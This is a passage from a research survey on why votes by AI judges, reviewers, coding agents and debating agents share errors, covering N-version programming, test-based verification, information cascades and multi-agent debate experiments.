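Kohli also replaced the plain vote count with more elaborate rules. Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the votes alone, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7%. Theory predicts this failure when judges share errors and so appear to confirm one another. The method's best result was on AlphaNLI, where accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about 11% of the gap to the independent benchmark.

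Weighting votes by the judges' measured accuracy gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other sets. But the judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so the weights could do little except break ties. The five weakest judges together had a weight of about 3.3, compared with 2.8 for the four strongest, so a majority of five always won. Weights that favored the more accurate judges more strongly might have done better on SNLI, where one judge was much more accurate than the panel.

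A third rule gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. It closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote count on AlphaNLI.

Panels that average numerical scores have a different problem, because one faulty judge can pull the average far from the other judges' scores. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, proves that this bias has no upper limit in its model of ordinary polling, and proposes a more robust way to combine the scores. This method should help with one faulty judge, but not with a mistake that most of the panel makes.

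### When the answer key is itself a vote

For three of Kohli's four datasets, the ground truth is the majority answer of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings that slightly fewer people chose. Kohli drew a third of each sample from the items that people disagreed about most, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. This makes the panel's accuracy of 72% hard to interpret.

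The finding that judges share errors is better supported, because disputed labels can't explain most of the dependence. The effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on those 179 clearer items, and it was lower on RewardBench, which has fixed answers.

Shared labeling conventions may explain some of the judges' common errors. On the MNLI items that every judge got wrong, about half of the errors were answers of "contradiction" where people had chosen another label. Kohli's prompt used the technical labels instead of everyday phrases such as "definitely not true". If the models apply "contradiction" more broadly than ordinary readers do, a difference in definition would be counted as a shared error.

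Kohli estimates that ten people provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on these datasets, about twice as many as the nine models. This comparison favours people because the simulated human votes come from the same labels that determine the correct answer. It also draws each vote from the pooled labels, so it can't capture habits that make one annotator repeatedly agree with another.

How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from three experts and five crowdworkers. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), two AI judges agreed with experts more closely than the crowd's median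 rating did on three of four criteria.

A crowd would therefore be a poor source of ground truth for technical answers, but a better one for Kohli's questions, which mostly concern what ordinary sentences mean.

### AI reviewers and human reviewers

Reviewing a research paper is a more realistic test of judging, because the reviewer must find faults in a long text as well as score it. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. They compared the results with the human reviews, discussions and decisions on record.

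Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as the reviewers' scores agreed with one another. But the eight models together matched independent human ratings only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 people would, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

Even when Wei and colleagues pooled all eight reviews, the models missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. This measure leaves out valid problems that only the models found. It also counts every human complaint as a weakness worth finding, although human reviewers often disagree about what is wrong with a paper.

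When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together without moving closer to human ratings. Something similar can happen with human reviewers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) describes an experiment on grant applications in which reviewers on the same panel agreed more after discussion, but the panels agreed less with each other.

Shared errors also affected the final recommendations. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that all nine AI adjudicators disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read the AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Part of this difference is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews.

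Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgment while also improving the panel's scores.

All these results measure AI judges against human judgment, so a model can score lower for finding a real flaw that the humans missed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This is consistent with the finding about panels, because a second AI review can add less than a second human review would, even when one AI review is better than one human review.

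Planted errors provide firmer ground truth. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles from leading journals, then inserted one methodological or statistical flaw into each and had the models review them again. The models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%. They had recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews of the original articles, so such a recommendation was weak evidence that a model had found the planted flaw.

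A model may also read an error without lowering its score. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in a paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the scores barely fell. For two of the three models, the average drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. In some reviews, the model may have repeated a number without recognizing the contradiction. Either way, averaging several such scores would hide the problem.

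### Checking where the reasoning diverges

An alternative to counting verdicts is to find the step at which two solutions part ways and check that step. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, built a system called AgentAuditor that does this for several agents' solutions to one problem:

1. It splits each solution into short steps, such as one calculation or one factual claim.
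2. It merges steps with similar meanings into a tree. Solutions follow the same path while they agree and branch where they differ.
3. At each fork, it gives an auditor model the shared steps before the fork and the next few steps on each branch. The auditor checks the arithmetic, logic and assumptions, then picks a branch.
4. It follows that branch to the next fork, and so on until it reaches an answer. It can keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong. If it can't settle on one of their answers, it falls back on the majority.

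In one example, most agents gave the wrong answer to a word problem about pizzas. The auditor rejected one branch because it mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another because it counted a person named Kate without any basis in the problem, which left the correct minority answer.

An auditor that is told how many agents support each branch may just pick the most popular one. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues trained theirs on forks where the known answer showed which branch was right. The correct branch was only sometimes the most popular, so the auditor couldn't rely on the number of supporters.

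AgentAuditor beat majority voting in all sixteen combinations of four ways of organising agents and four sets of questions, by 1.0 to 5.7 points and by 3.2 points on average. The table shows how often each method returned the correct answer to school maths problems from GSM8K when the majority was right and when it was wrong.

| Method | Majority right | Majority wrong, but a minority right |
|---|---|---|
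| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that reads the full solutions | 89.6% | 6.7% |
| Model that solves the problem again | 76.9% | 34.7% |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3% | 65.4% |

The ordinary judge seldom chose the correct answer when only a minority of solutions gave it. A model that solved the problem again found the correct answer in these cases about five times as often, which suggests that reading the existing solutions led the judge towards the popular mistake. But solving the problem again also replaced many correct majority answers with wrong ones. The ordinary judge did better on AMC, a set of competition problems, where it chose the correct answer in 72.7% of such cases.

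AgentAuditor also used fewer tokens per problem than the ordinary judge, 973 compared with 1,762, because it read short excerpts instead of full solutions. Its higher accuracy may come from its special training, which requires problems with known answers, as well as from checking the forks.

The method can't correct a mistake that every agent makes, because no branch of the tree then leads to the correct answer. It would miss unanimous errors like those on Kohli's panel.

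AgentAuditor also has less to correct when the agents are already accurate. Yang and colleagues used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the gains shrank even within that range. On GSM8K, AgentAuditor added 3.3 to 4.1 points with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. It added only 0.4 to 0.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose majority vote was already right on 92% to 94% of the problems.

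## Experiments with code, where answers can be run

A judge can only read a solution, but a computer can run a program and record what it does. Two correct programs seldom have the same text. One may use a loop where the other uses a formula, and even programs with the same structure may name their variables differently. If votes were counted by matching identical texts, nearly every program would get one vote. Programs whose texts differ by a single character can also behave differently.

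### Voting on what programs do

The alternative is to run all the candidate programs on the same inputs, group those that give the same outputs, and return a program from the largest group. This doesn't require knowing the correct outputs.

Suppose a model writes five functions that test whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. Functions A and B apply the full rule, while C, D and E only check whether the year is divisible by 4.

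| Input | A and B | C, D and E | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | no | no | no |
| 2024 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2000 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1900 | no | yes | no |

On the first three inputs all five functions agree, so the vote is unanimous even though most of the functions are wrong. Adding 1900 splits them three to two, and the larger group has the bug. The vote still picks a wrong program, but someone checking the split only needs to find out whether 1900 was a leap year, which is much easier than reviewing five programs.

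AlphaCode, a system that DeepMind built for programming contests in 2022, used this kind of grouping. It generated a huge number of programs for each problem and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then ran the rest on new inputs, grouped them by their outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Since it could submit ten programs, the correct group didn't have to be the largest.

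CodeT, from the same year, also had the model write tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then grouped programs that passed the same tests. In the simplest version, it scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed.

Suppose the model writes five tests for ordinary years and one for 1900. If the test for 1900 is correct, A and B pass all six tests and score 12, while C, D and E pass five and score 15, so the wrong group still wins. The model would need to write three correct tests for century years like 1900 to reverse the result. If it instead makes the same error as C, D and E and writes a test that expects 1900 to be a leap year, the wrong group wins by 18 to 10.

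Liu tested grouping programs by behaviour on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with extensive tests. When all the models' programs gave identical outputs on a shared set of inputs, they passed the held-out tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the outputs differed. Agreement was a useful signal, with an AUROC of 0.748, but about one unanimous program in twenty was still wrong. Short functions are also a favourable case, because generating inputs and comparing outputs is much easier for them than for a change to a large application.

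### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers were already using agreement between programs in the 1970s. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions of a program from the same specification. The system runs all the versions on every input and uses the output that most of them give. Some supporters also proposed that testers run two versions on many inputs and, instead of checking the outputs, assume they were correct whenever the versions matched.

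Both uses depend on the versions rarely failing together. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students couldn't discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment.

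The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted a program as failing on an input if any of its 241 output values differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs.

Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Given the programs' individual failure rates, independent failures would have coincided on about 126. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

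Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. Other programs, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, missed the case where the angle between them was 180 degrees. The shared failures involved programs from both universities.

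Voting still helped a lot. The first two figures below come from Knight and Leveson's later summary of their results, and the third is derived from the programs' individual failure counts.

| | Failures per million inputs |
|---|---|
| Average single program | about 700 |
| Average majority of three programs | about 40 |
| Average majority of three, if failures were independent | about 1 |

A majority vote of three programs failed far less often than a single program, but about forty times as often as it would have if their errors had been independent. A vote of all 27 would have been right on every input, because at least 19 programs were correct each time. Voting was still useful despite the shared errors, but they were a serious problem for anyone who needed the reliability expected from independent programs.

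### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. Knight and Leveson quote and answer their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the students who wrote the programs hadn't followed a rigorous development process, that the programs were too small and too lightly tested, and that the critics' own experiments had found few identical faults.

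Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than the programs in the critics' experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults, while a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even when their faults differ. None of the critics' experiments had tested statistically whether failures were independent.

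Critics objected to how Knight and Leveson defined failure. If two of three programs fail but give different wrong outputs, there is no majority, so the system needn't return a wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted this as a failure because a missile system has to produce an answer. A person choosing among AI-written programs can often choose none of them, so for them it is useful to distinguish between programs that give the same wrong output and programs that give different ones.

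The critics may have been right that a stricter process would remove more shared faults, but they offered no controlled comparison. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities later reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, both co-wrote the journal version, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991). Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability that life-critical software requires.

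### The same experiment with AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. Each of 23 models tried to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed 200 random tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

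The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points are nearly in a line, that circle is enormous, but a much smaller one can contain them. The study's pairwise comparisons imply that 16 of the 48 programs, spread across all three languages, failed on exactly the same inputs, so any two of them would outvote a correct third program on those inputs.

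Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three, which they consider strong evidence that the technique is useful. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that program. Voting is good at removing an outlier like this, but it did much less to correct the mistake that many programs shared.

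This is also only one problem, and a famous one, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 contest problems and twelve models. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

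Reliability rose from 88% for one program to 90% for three and 91% for five. The 88% is hard to reconcile with the study's other counts, which imply that only 68% of the remaining programs passed every test. The comparisons between groups are more informative. Groups of three programs written by more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, compared with 27% for three programs by the same model. Using different programming languages helped less, and using different prompts hardly helped.

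The best pair of models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, was 97% reliable, slightly less than GPT-OSS alone at 98%. As with the question-answering panels, someone who can identify the best model may get better results by using it alone.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. The study's overlap score, which is zero when failures are independent, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. But there were about twice as many edge-case tests, and the score rises with the number of tests even if the correlation stays the same. Converted to correlations, the scores are roughly 0.68 and 0.77, a smaller difference.

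The researchers also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, but most made the same mistake. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs that share a mistake can therefore look independent. This can help when programs are grouped by behaviour, because the wrong ones may split into several small groups and let a correct group win.

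### What a test suite changes

When a test suite can check programs, the correct one doesn't need to be common among the attempts. A system can keep generating programs until one passes, so one correct attempt in a thousand may be enough. However, *Large Language Monkeys* cautions that software tests are imperfect verifiers.

More attempts give a weak suite more opportunities to pass a wrong program. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a single task. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is correct, *t* the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. The chance that an attempt is correct and passes is *a* = *tp*, and the chance that any attempt passes is *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After up to *N* attempts,

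chance of returning a correct program = (*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ].

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one program passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The other part, *a*/*s*, is the share of passing programs that are correct. More attempts can't change this share, so the overall result can't exceed it.

Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard, and a model solves easy tasks in 50% of its attempts and hard ones in 1%. The tests accept every correct program and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first program that passes.

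| Attempts allowed | Returns a correct program | Returns a wrong program | Returns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 27.1% |
| 100 | 56.0% | 43.9% | 0.1% |

Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds less than five points of correct programs and more than 22 points of wrong ones. After 10 attempts, the system has already solved nearly all the easy tasks. The model writes so few correct solutions to the hard tasks that most of the programs that pass are wrong.

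Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They accepted programs that passed HumanEval's original tests, then checked them with the much larger HumanEval+ suite. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained no decimals.

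Programs that passed the tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, passing programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, and no number of extra attempts could close that gap. The problem came mostly from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so improving those tests would have helped more than extra attempts.

Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts a user should allow. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined. If the harm is great enough, the best limit is zero. These limits depend on the models and tests, and the models are now old. Attempts need no such limit when a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, because extra attempts can't produce a false success.

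Iyengar confirmed on three sets of programming tasks that a *wrong* program is more likely to pass if a stronger model wrote it. This is consistent with the finding about weak models. Suppose a strong model writes 20 wrong programs in 100 attempts and three of them pass the tests, while a weak model writes 80 wrong programs and four pass. The strong model's wrong programs pass more often (15% compared with 5%), perhaps because their errors are subtler. But only about 4% of its passing programs are wrong, compared with 17% of the weak model's. Developers still need better tests as models improve to catch the remaining errors.

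### When the programmer also writes the tests

The test suites in these experiments existed before the models wrote any code, but in practice agents often write the code and the tests together. *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that the tests are then no longer independent evidence, and that users must check whether the tests match what they wanted as well as whether the code works. For example, an agent that treats every fourth year as a leap year can write a faulty function and a test that wrongly expects 1900 to be a leap year, then truthfully report that the test passes.

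People have the same difficulty. In their reply to their critics, Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight program versions in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as the programmers.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured what happens when agents rely on their own checks over a long project. They took changes from the histories of 140 Python projects and arranged them into 280 chains of 20 requests. An agent received each request in a new conversation, along with the code as it stood after the previous request. It could run the code and write tests, and it submitted the work when it judged the request complete. Hidden tests, based on those written by the project's developers, then checked the result. The agent never learned the outcome,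 and the next request followed even if the work was wrong.

The ten models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. When they worked on one request at a time, starting from correct code, they completed 95% of requests on average. Within the chains, each model completed between 66% and 84% of requests. On average, the models finished 51% of the chains with every hidden test passing, ranging from 39% for the weakest model to 67% for the strongest.

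Much of this drop comes from small chances of failure compounding over many requests. If each of 20 requests had a separate 5% chance of failing, only 36% of chains would have no failures. In the experiment, 39% of chains never missed a request or newly broke a test. The other successful chains made a mistake but recovered before the end.

The agents seldom noticed their mistakes, however, and later requests failed more often as the mistakes accumulated. These are averages across the ten models:

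| Earlier requests still failing | Next request fails |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| One | 11.7% |
| Two | 17.6% |
| Three or more | 26.4% |

Mistakes tend to occur in difficult parts of a project, so the next request may also be harder. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of the broken code, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents the same requests but started them from the developers' correct code. Their failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower than when they built on an unnoticed mistake, so the broken code caused much of the increase in failures. When earlier code had passed the hidden tests, it made little difference whether an agent or a person had written it. The agents' own tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake.

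### Agents as reviewers and the value of an outside check

A second agent could review the code for each request before work on the next one begins. To test this, the ten models each reviewed 2,180 finished implementations, half of them wrong. Their judgments were correct 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for accepting every implementation.

The models failed in two opposite ways. Seven of them, including all four Claude models, accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. The test was difficult because every wrong implementation was one that an agent had already considered finished. A reviewer in an unattended project would need to catch this kind of mistake, though reviewers might do better on more obvious ones.

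In another experiment, a very small amount of outside information helped more. After each failed request, the agent received the message "verification failed" and had one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help, so the improvement came from learning that something was wrong. However, the repairs also increased the share of chains in which a previously passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

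More specific feedback worked better. Telling two of the models once which tests had failed helped about as much as three rounds of the general message. The outside check also helped when it made mistakes. When the researchers also rejected one correct submission in ten at random, the share of completed chains fell by at most two points. A person who tries each new feature and reports what went wrong can therefore help an agent considerably, even if they sometimes raise a false alarm.

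## Experiments in which voters see what others said

The message "verification failed" came from hidden tests, so it provided information about the code itself. Voters more often learn what other voters think. Visitors to a public site usually see an answer's score before they vote, and developers sometimes have AI agents read one another's answers and revise their own. Seeing other voters' opinions can spread a correct answer, but it can also lead many voters to repeat one voter's mistake.

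### One early upvote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, tested the effect of a visible score on a site where people share news and rate comments. They gave one upvote to randomly chosen new comments and compared them with comments they had left alone. The extra vote made positive ratings 32% more likely, so if 50 in a thousand viewers would normally upvote a comment, about 66 would do so after the extra vote. Final ratings rose by 25% on average. Because the choice of comments was random, differences in quality can't explain these increases.

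When the researchers gave a comment a false downvote instead, other users tended to correct the score. The effect of false upvotes lasted, partly because they changed people's opinions and partly because they drew more voters to the comment on a site where people like to upvote. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning that a score depends partly on which votes happened to come first. In MIT's press release, *Views you can use?* (2013), Aral argued that sites should keep ratings but design them to be fairer and to give people less reason to manipulate them.

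This experiment can't show whether influence makes crowds less accurate, because a comment on the news can seldom be judged correct or incorrect. Lorenz and colleagues (2011) used questions about factual quantities, where accuracy can be measured. People gave an estimate, saw other people's estimates, and estimated again. The estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole got no closer to the truth.

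Other experiments seem to contradict this. In one task from *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, groups of six people guessed a proportion three times and saw one another's guesses between rounds. The median person's error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8.

Both results can be true because one is about the group's answer and the other is about its members' individual answers. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their average is 110, and they are off by 30 on average. If they all move to 110, each is off by only 10, but the group's average hasn't improved. The three people also now seem certain, and anyone looking at their guesses can no longer see the wide disagreement that would have been a useful warning.

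Influence sometimes changes the group's answer. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. They found that the effect of influence depends on how the first estimates are distributed and on how far influence is concentrated in a few people.

### Two early errors

*A normative theory of luck* gives two reasons why people copy others. They may feel uncomfortable going against the crowd, or they may believe that other people know more than they do. Copying for the second reason can be sensible for each voter and still make the vote unreliable. Economists described this problem in 1992 and called it an information cascade.

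Suppose ten voters choose between answer A, which is correct, and answer B. Each voter privately checks the question, with a 70% chance of being right. They then vote one at a time, and each sees the earlier votes. Each voter picks the answer with more support, counting their own check as one vote, and follows their own check if there is a tie.

| Voter | Own check favours | Earlier votes | Vote |
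|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | none | B |
| 2 | B | 1 for B | B |
| 3 | A | 2 for B | B |
| 4 | A | 3 for B | B |
| 5 to 10 | A | all for B | B |

The third voter reasons correctly. Their own check cancels one of the two votes for B, and the remaining vote makes B 70% likely. But they would have voted for B whatever their check had shown, so their vote gives the fourth voter no new information. The same is true of everyone after them. The final vote is ten to zero for B, although eight of the ten checks favoured A, and the effective number of votes is two.

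The first two checks are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. Otherwise they disagree and cancel out, and the next two voters are in the same position as the first two. In a long sequence, the vote settles on the wrong answer 9 times out of 58, or 15.5% of the time. Adding more voters doesn't reduce this, whereas a thousand independent voters would almost never have a wrong majority.

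A late voter who copies is right 84.5% of the time instead of 70%, so copying is in that voter's interest. But it hurts later voters and anyone who reads the final count, because they never learn what the private checks showed.

### A debate, round by round

Votes in this example carry no reasons. AI agents can also exchange arguments, and the hope is that good arguments will win. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested the usual procedure, called multi-agent debate, with five copies of the same model:

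1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with the other agents' answers, and writes a new answer. All five do this at the same time.
3. They repeat the second step for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The most common answer in the last round wins.

A vote on the first answers is available before any debate begins, so the fair test is whether the debate improves on that vote. Choi and colleagues also tried a sparse version of debate, in which each agent sees only some of the other agents' answers, and a centralised one, in which one agent combines all the answers. The table gives average accuracy on seven question sets covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, common sense and people's preferences between replies.

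| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Full debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Full debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse debate, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Sparse debate, 5 rounds | 71.6% | 67.5% |
| Centralised debate, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |
| Centralised debate, 5 rounds | 66.7% | 56.7% |

No version of debate beat the plain vote on average, and full and sparse debates got worse with more rounds. For Qwen, much of the difference comes from arithmetic, where its vote was right on 99% of the questions before the debate and 67% after five rounds. Without the arithmetic questions, Qwen's two-round debate and plain vote scored about the same, at 73.4% and 73.2%. Llama's plain vote still scored about 2.5 points higher than its two-round debate.

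When the agents played different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, most of the debates on medical questions beat the vote, by less than two points.

### Why debate can leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each agent has an urn of balls, each standing for an answer. The agent's belief in an answer is that answer's share of the balls, and it answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it has seen, including its own.

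Suppose each of five agents starts with six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five first answers will be correct. If each agent adds one ball for every answer, it then has nine correct balls out of fifteen, which is still 60%. In a particular debate, the agents might see four correct answers, which raises their belief in the correct answer to 67%, or two, which lowers it to 53%. Averaged over all possible debates, these changes cancel out. Mathematicians call a process whose expected next value equals its current value a martingale.

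The proof assumes symmetry, meaning that an agent's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees. Five copies of one model that all see one another's answers meet this condition. The condition fails if an agent with a 60% belief, or six correct balls out of ten, sees five answers from a group that is right 80% of the time. On average, the agent then adds four correct balls and one wrong one, which raises its belief to ten out of fifteen, or 67%. A strong agent that sees answers from a weaker group gets worse in the same way.

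Debate can make the final vote less accurate even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. In the first example, each agent is right 60% of the time both before and after one round of debate, but a vote of the five agents falls from 68.3% to 67.5% accuracy. After the round, the agents have learned from the same five answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

The model also leaves out the reasons agents give, so an answer backed by a proof counts the same as a guess. Choi and colleagues found that agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the model predicts. Qwen's arithmetic results are hard to reconcile with that. A single agent was right 81% of the time, but accuracy after a five-round debate was 67%. The debate seems to have made the answers worse, perhaps because a small language model handled the longer prompts poorly.

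The researchers tested how much a debate could gain if correct answers had an advantage. They "locked" every correct answer so that the agent giving it never changed it. This raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84%, but it requires knowing the correct answers in advance. They also tried two rules that don't require this. Under one, agents keep an answer that matches the majority, and under the other, they sometimes switch to the majority's answer. Both rules did better than ordinary debate, but neither beat the plain vote, which averaged 76.9%.

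### When debate beats a vote

Arguments can help if agents judge their quality. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions, which *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes. In the model used for the proof, an agent considers different ways of understanding the question and judges how well each accounts for all the answers it has read. The proof requires at least one of the first answers to be a "correct seed", meaning that it fits the right understanding of the question better than it fits any wrong one.

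Suppose an agent starts out undecided between two possible understandings. Another agent gives a careful, correct solution that is 20 times as likely under the right understanding as under the wrong one. Three others give vague, wrong solutions, each twice as likely under the wrong understanding as under the right one. The odds in favour of the right understanding are then 20 to 8 (2 × 2 × 2), or 2.5 to 1, so the undecided agent becomes 71% confident in it, even though a vote among the other four would go three to one against it.

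With five vague wrong solutions instead of three, the odds become 20 to 32, and confidence in the right understanding drops to 38%. That drop would be reasonable if the five solutions were separate evidence, but if they all come from one misconception, the calculation counts the same mistake five times. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) likewise concludes from this kind of model that debate strengthens correct answers when the responses are diverse and can entrench mistakes when they are correlated.

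Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, separate a debate's gains from its losses with a formula:

gain over the vote = *HR* + *NI* − *VL*.

Here *H* is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the correct answer but the vote is wrong, *N* is the share on which no agent starts with it, and *V* is the share on which the vote is right. After the debate, the answer is correct on a fraction *R* of the first group and *I* of the second, and wrong on a fraction *L* of the third.

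If the vote is right on 70% of questions and *H* and *N* make up 15% each, a debate that recovers 40% of *H*, solves 10% of *N* and spoils 5% of the questions the vote got right raises accuracy by 6 + 1.5 − 3.5 = 4 points. If it spoils 12% of those questions instead, accuracy falls by 0.9 points. Because the vote is already right on most questions, spoiling even a small share of them can cancel the gain from recovering a large share of *H*.

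Zhao and colleagues used Alibaba's Qwen3-4B to compare a vote among 20 attempts with a debate among four agents that used a similar amount of computation. Debate was more accurate on average across eight sets of questions, at 74.8% against 71.6%. But most of the gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. On the other seven sets, average accuracy rose only from 77.5% to 78.3%. Debate barely improved accuracy with the older Qwen2.5-3B, so the benefit may depend on a model's ability to recognise a good argument.

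Zhao's team also selected agents that tended to solve different questions, which raised the chance that at least one started with the correct answer. This improved the results further. The debate still helped when the team controlled for the effect of the final answering step.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, increase diversity by generating more answers than the debate needs and starting it with a set that contains as many different ones as possible. Suppose ten attempts produce "12" seven times and three other numbers once each. Five starting answers chosen this way would include "12" twice and each of the others once, reducing the lead of "12" from six votes to one. This helps if one of the other numbers is right, but it discards useful evidence if "12" is right. Their proof that diversity helps assumes that a debate with more distinct starting answers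 is at least as likely to succeed.

They also train agents to give a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer and to take the other agents' scores into account. Confident answers then count for more, which breaks the symmetry in Choi's model and helps if confident answers are right more often. The two changes together beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six question sets. But the training needs an answer key, because it rewards agents for correct answers.

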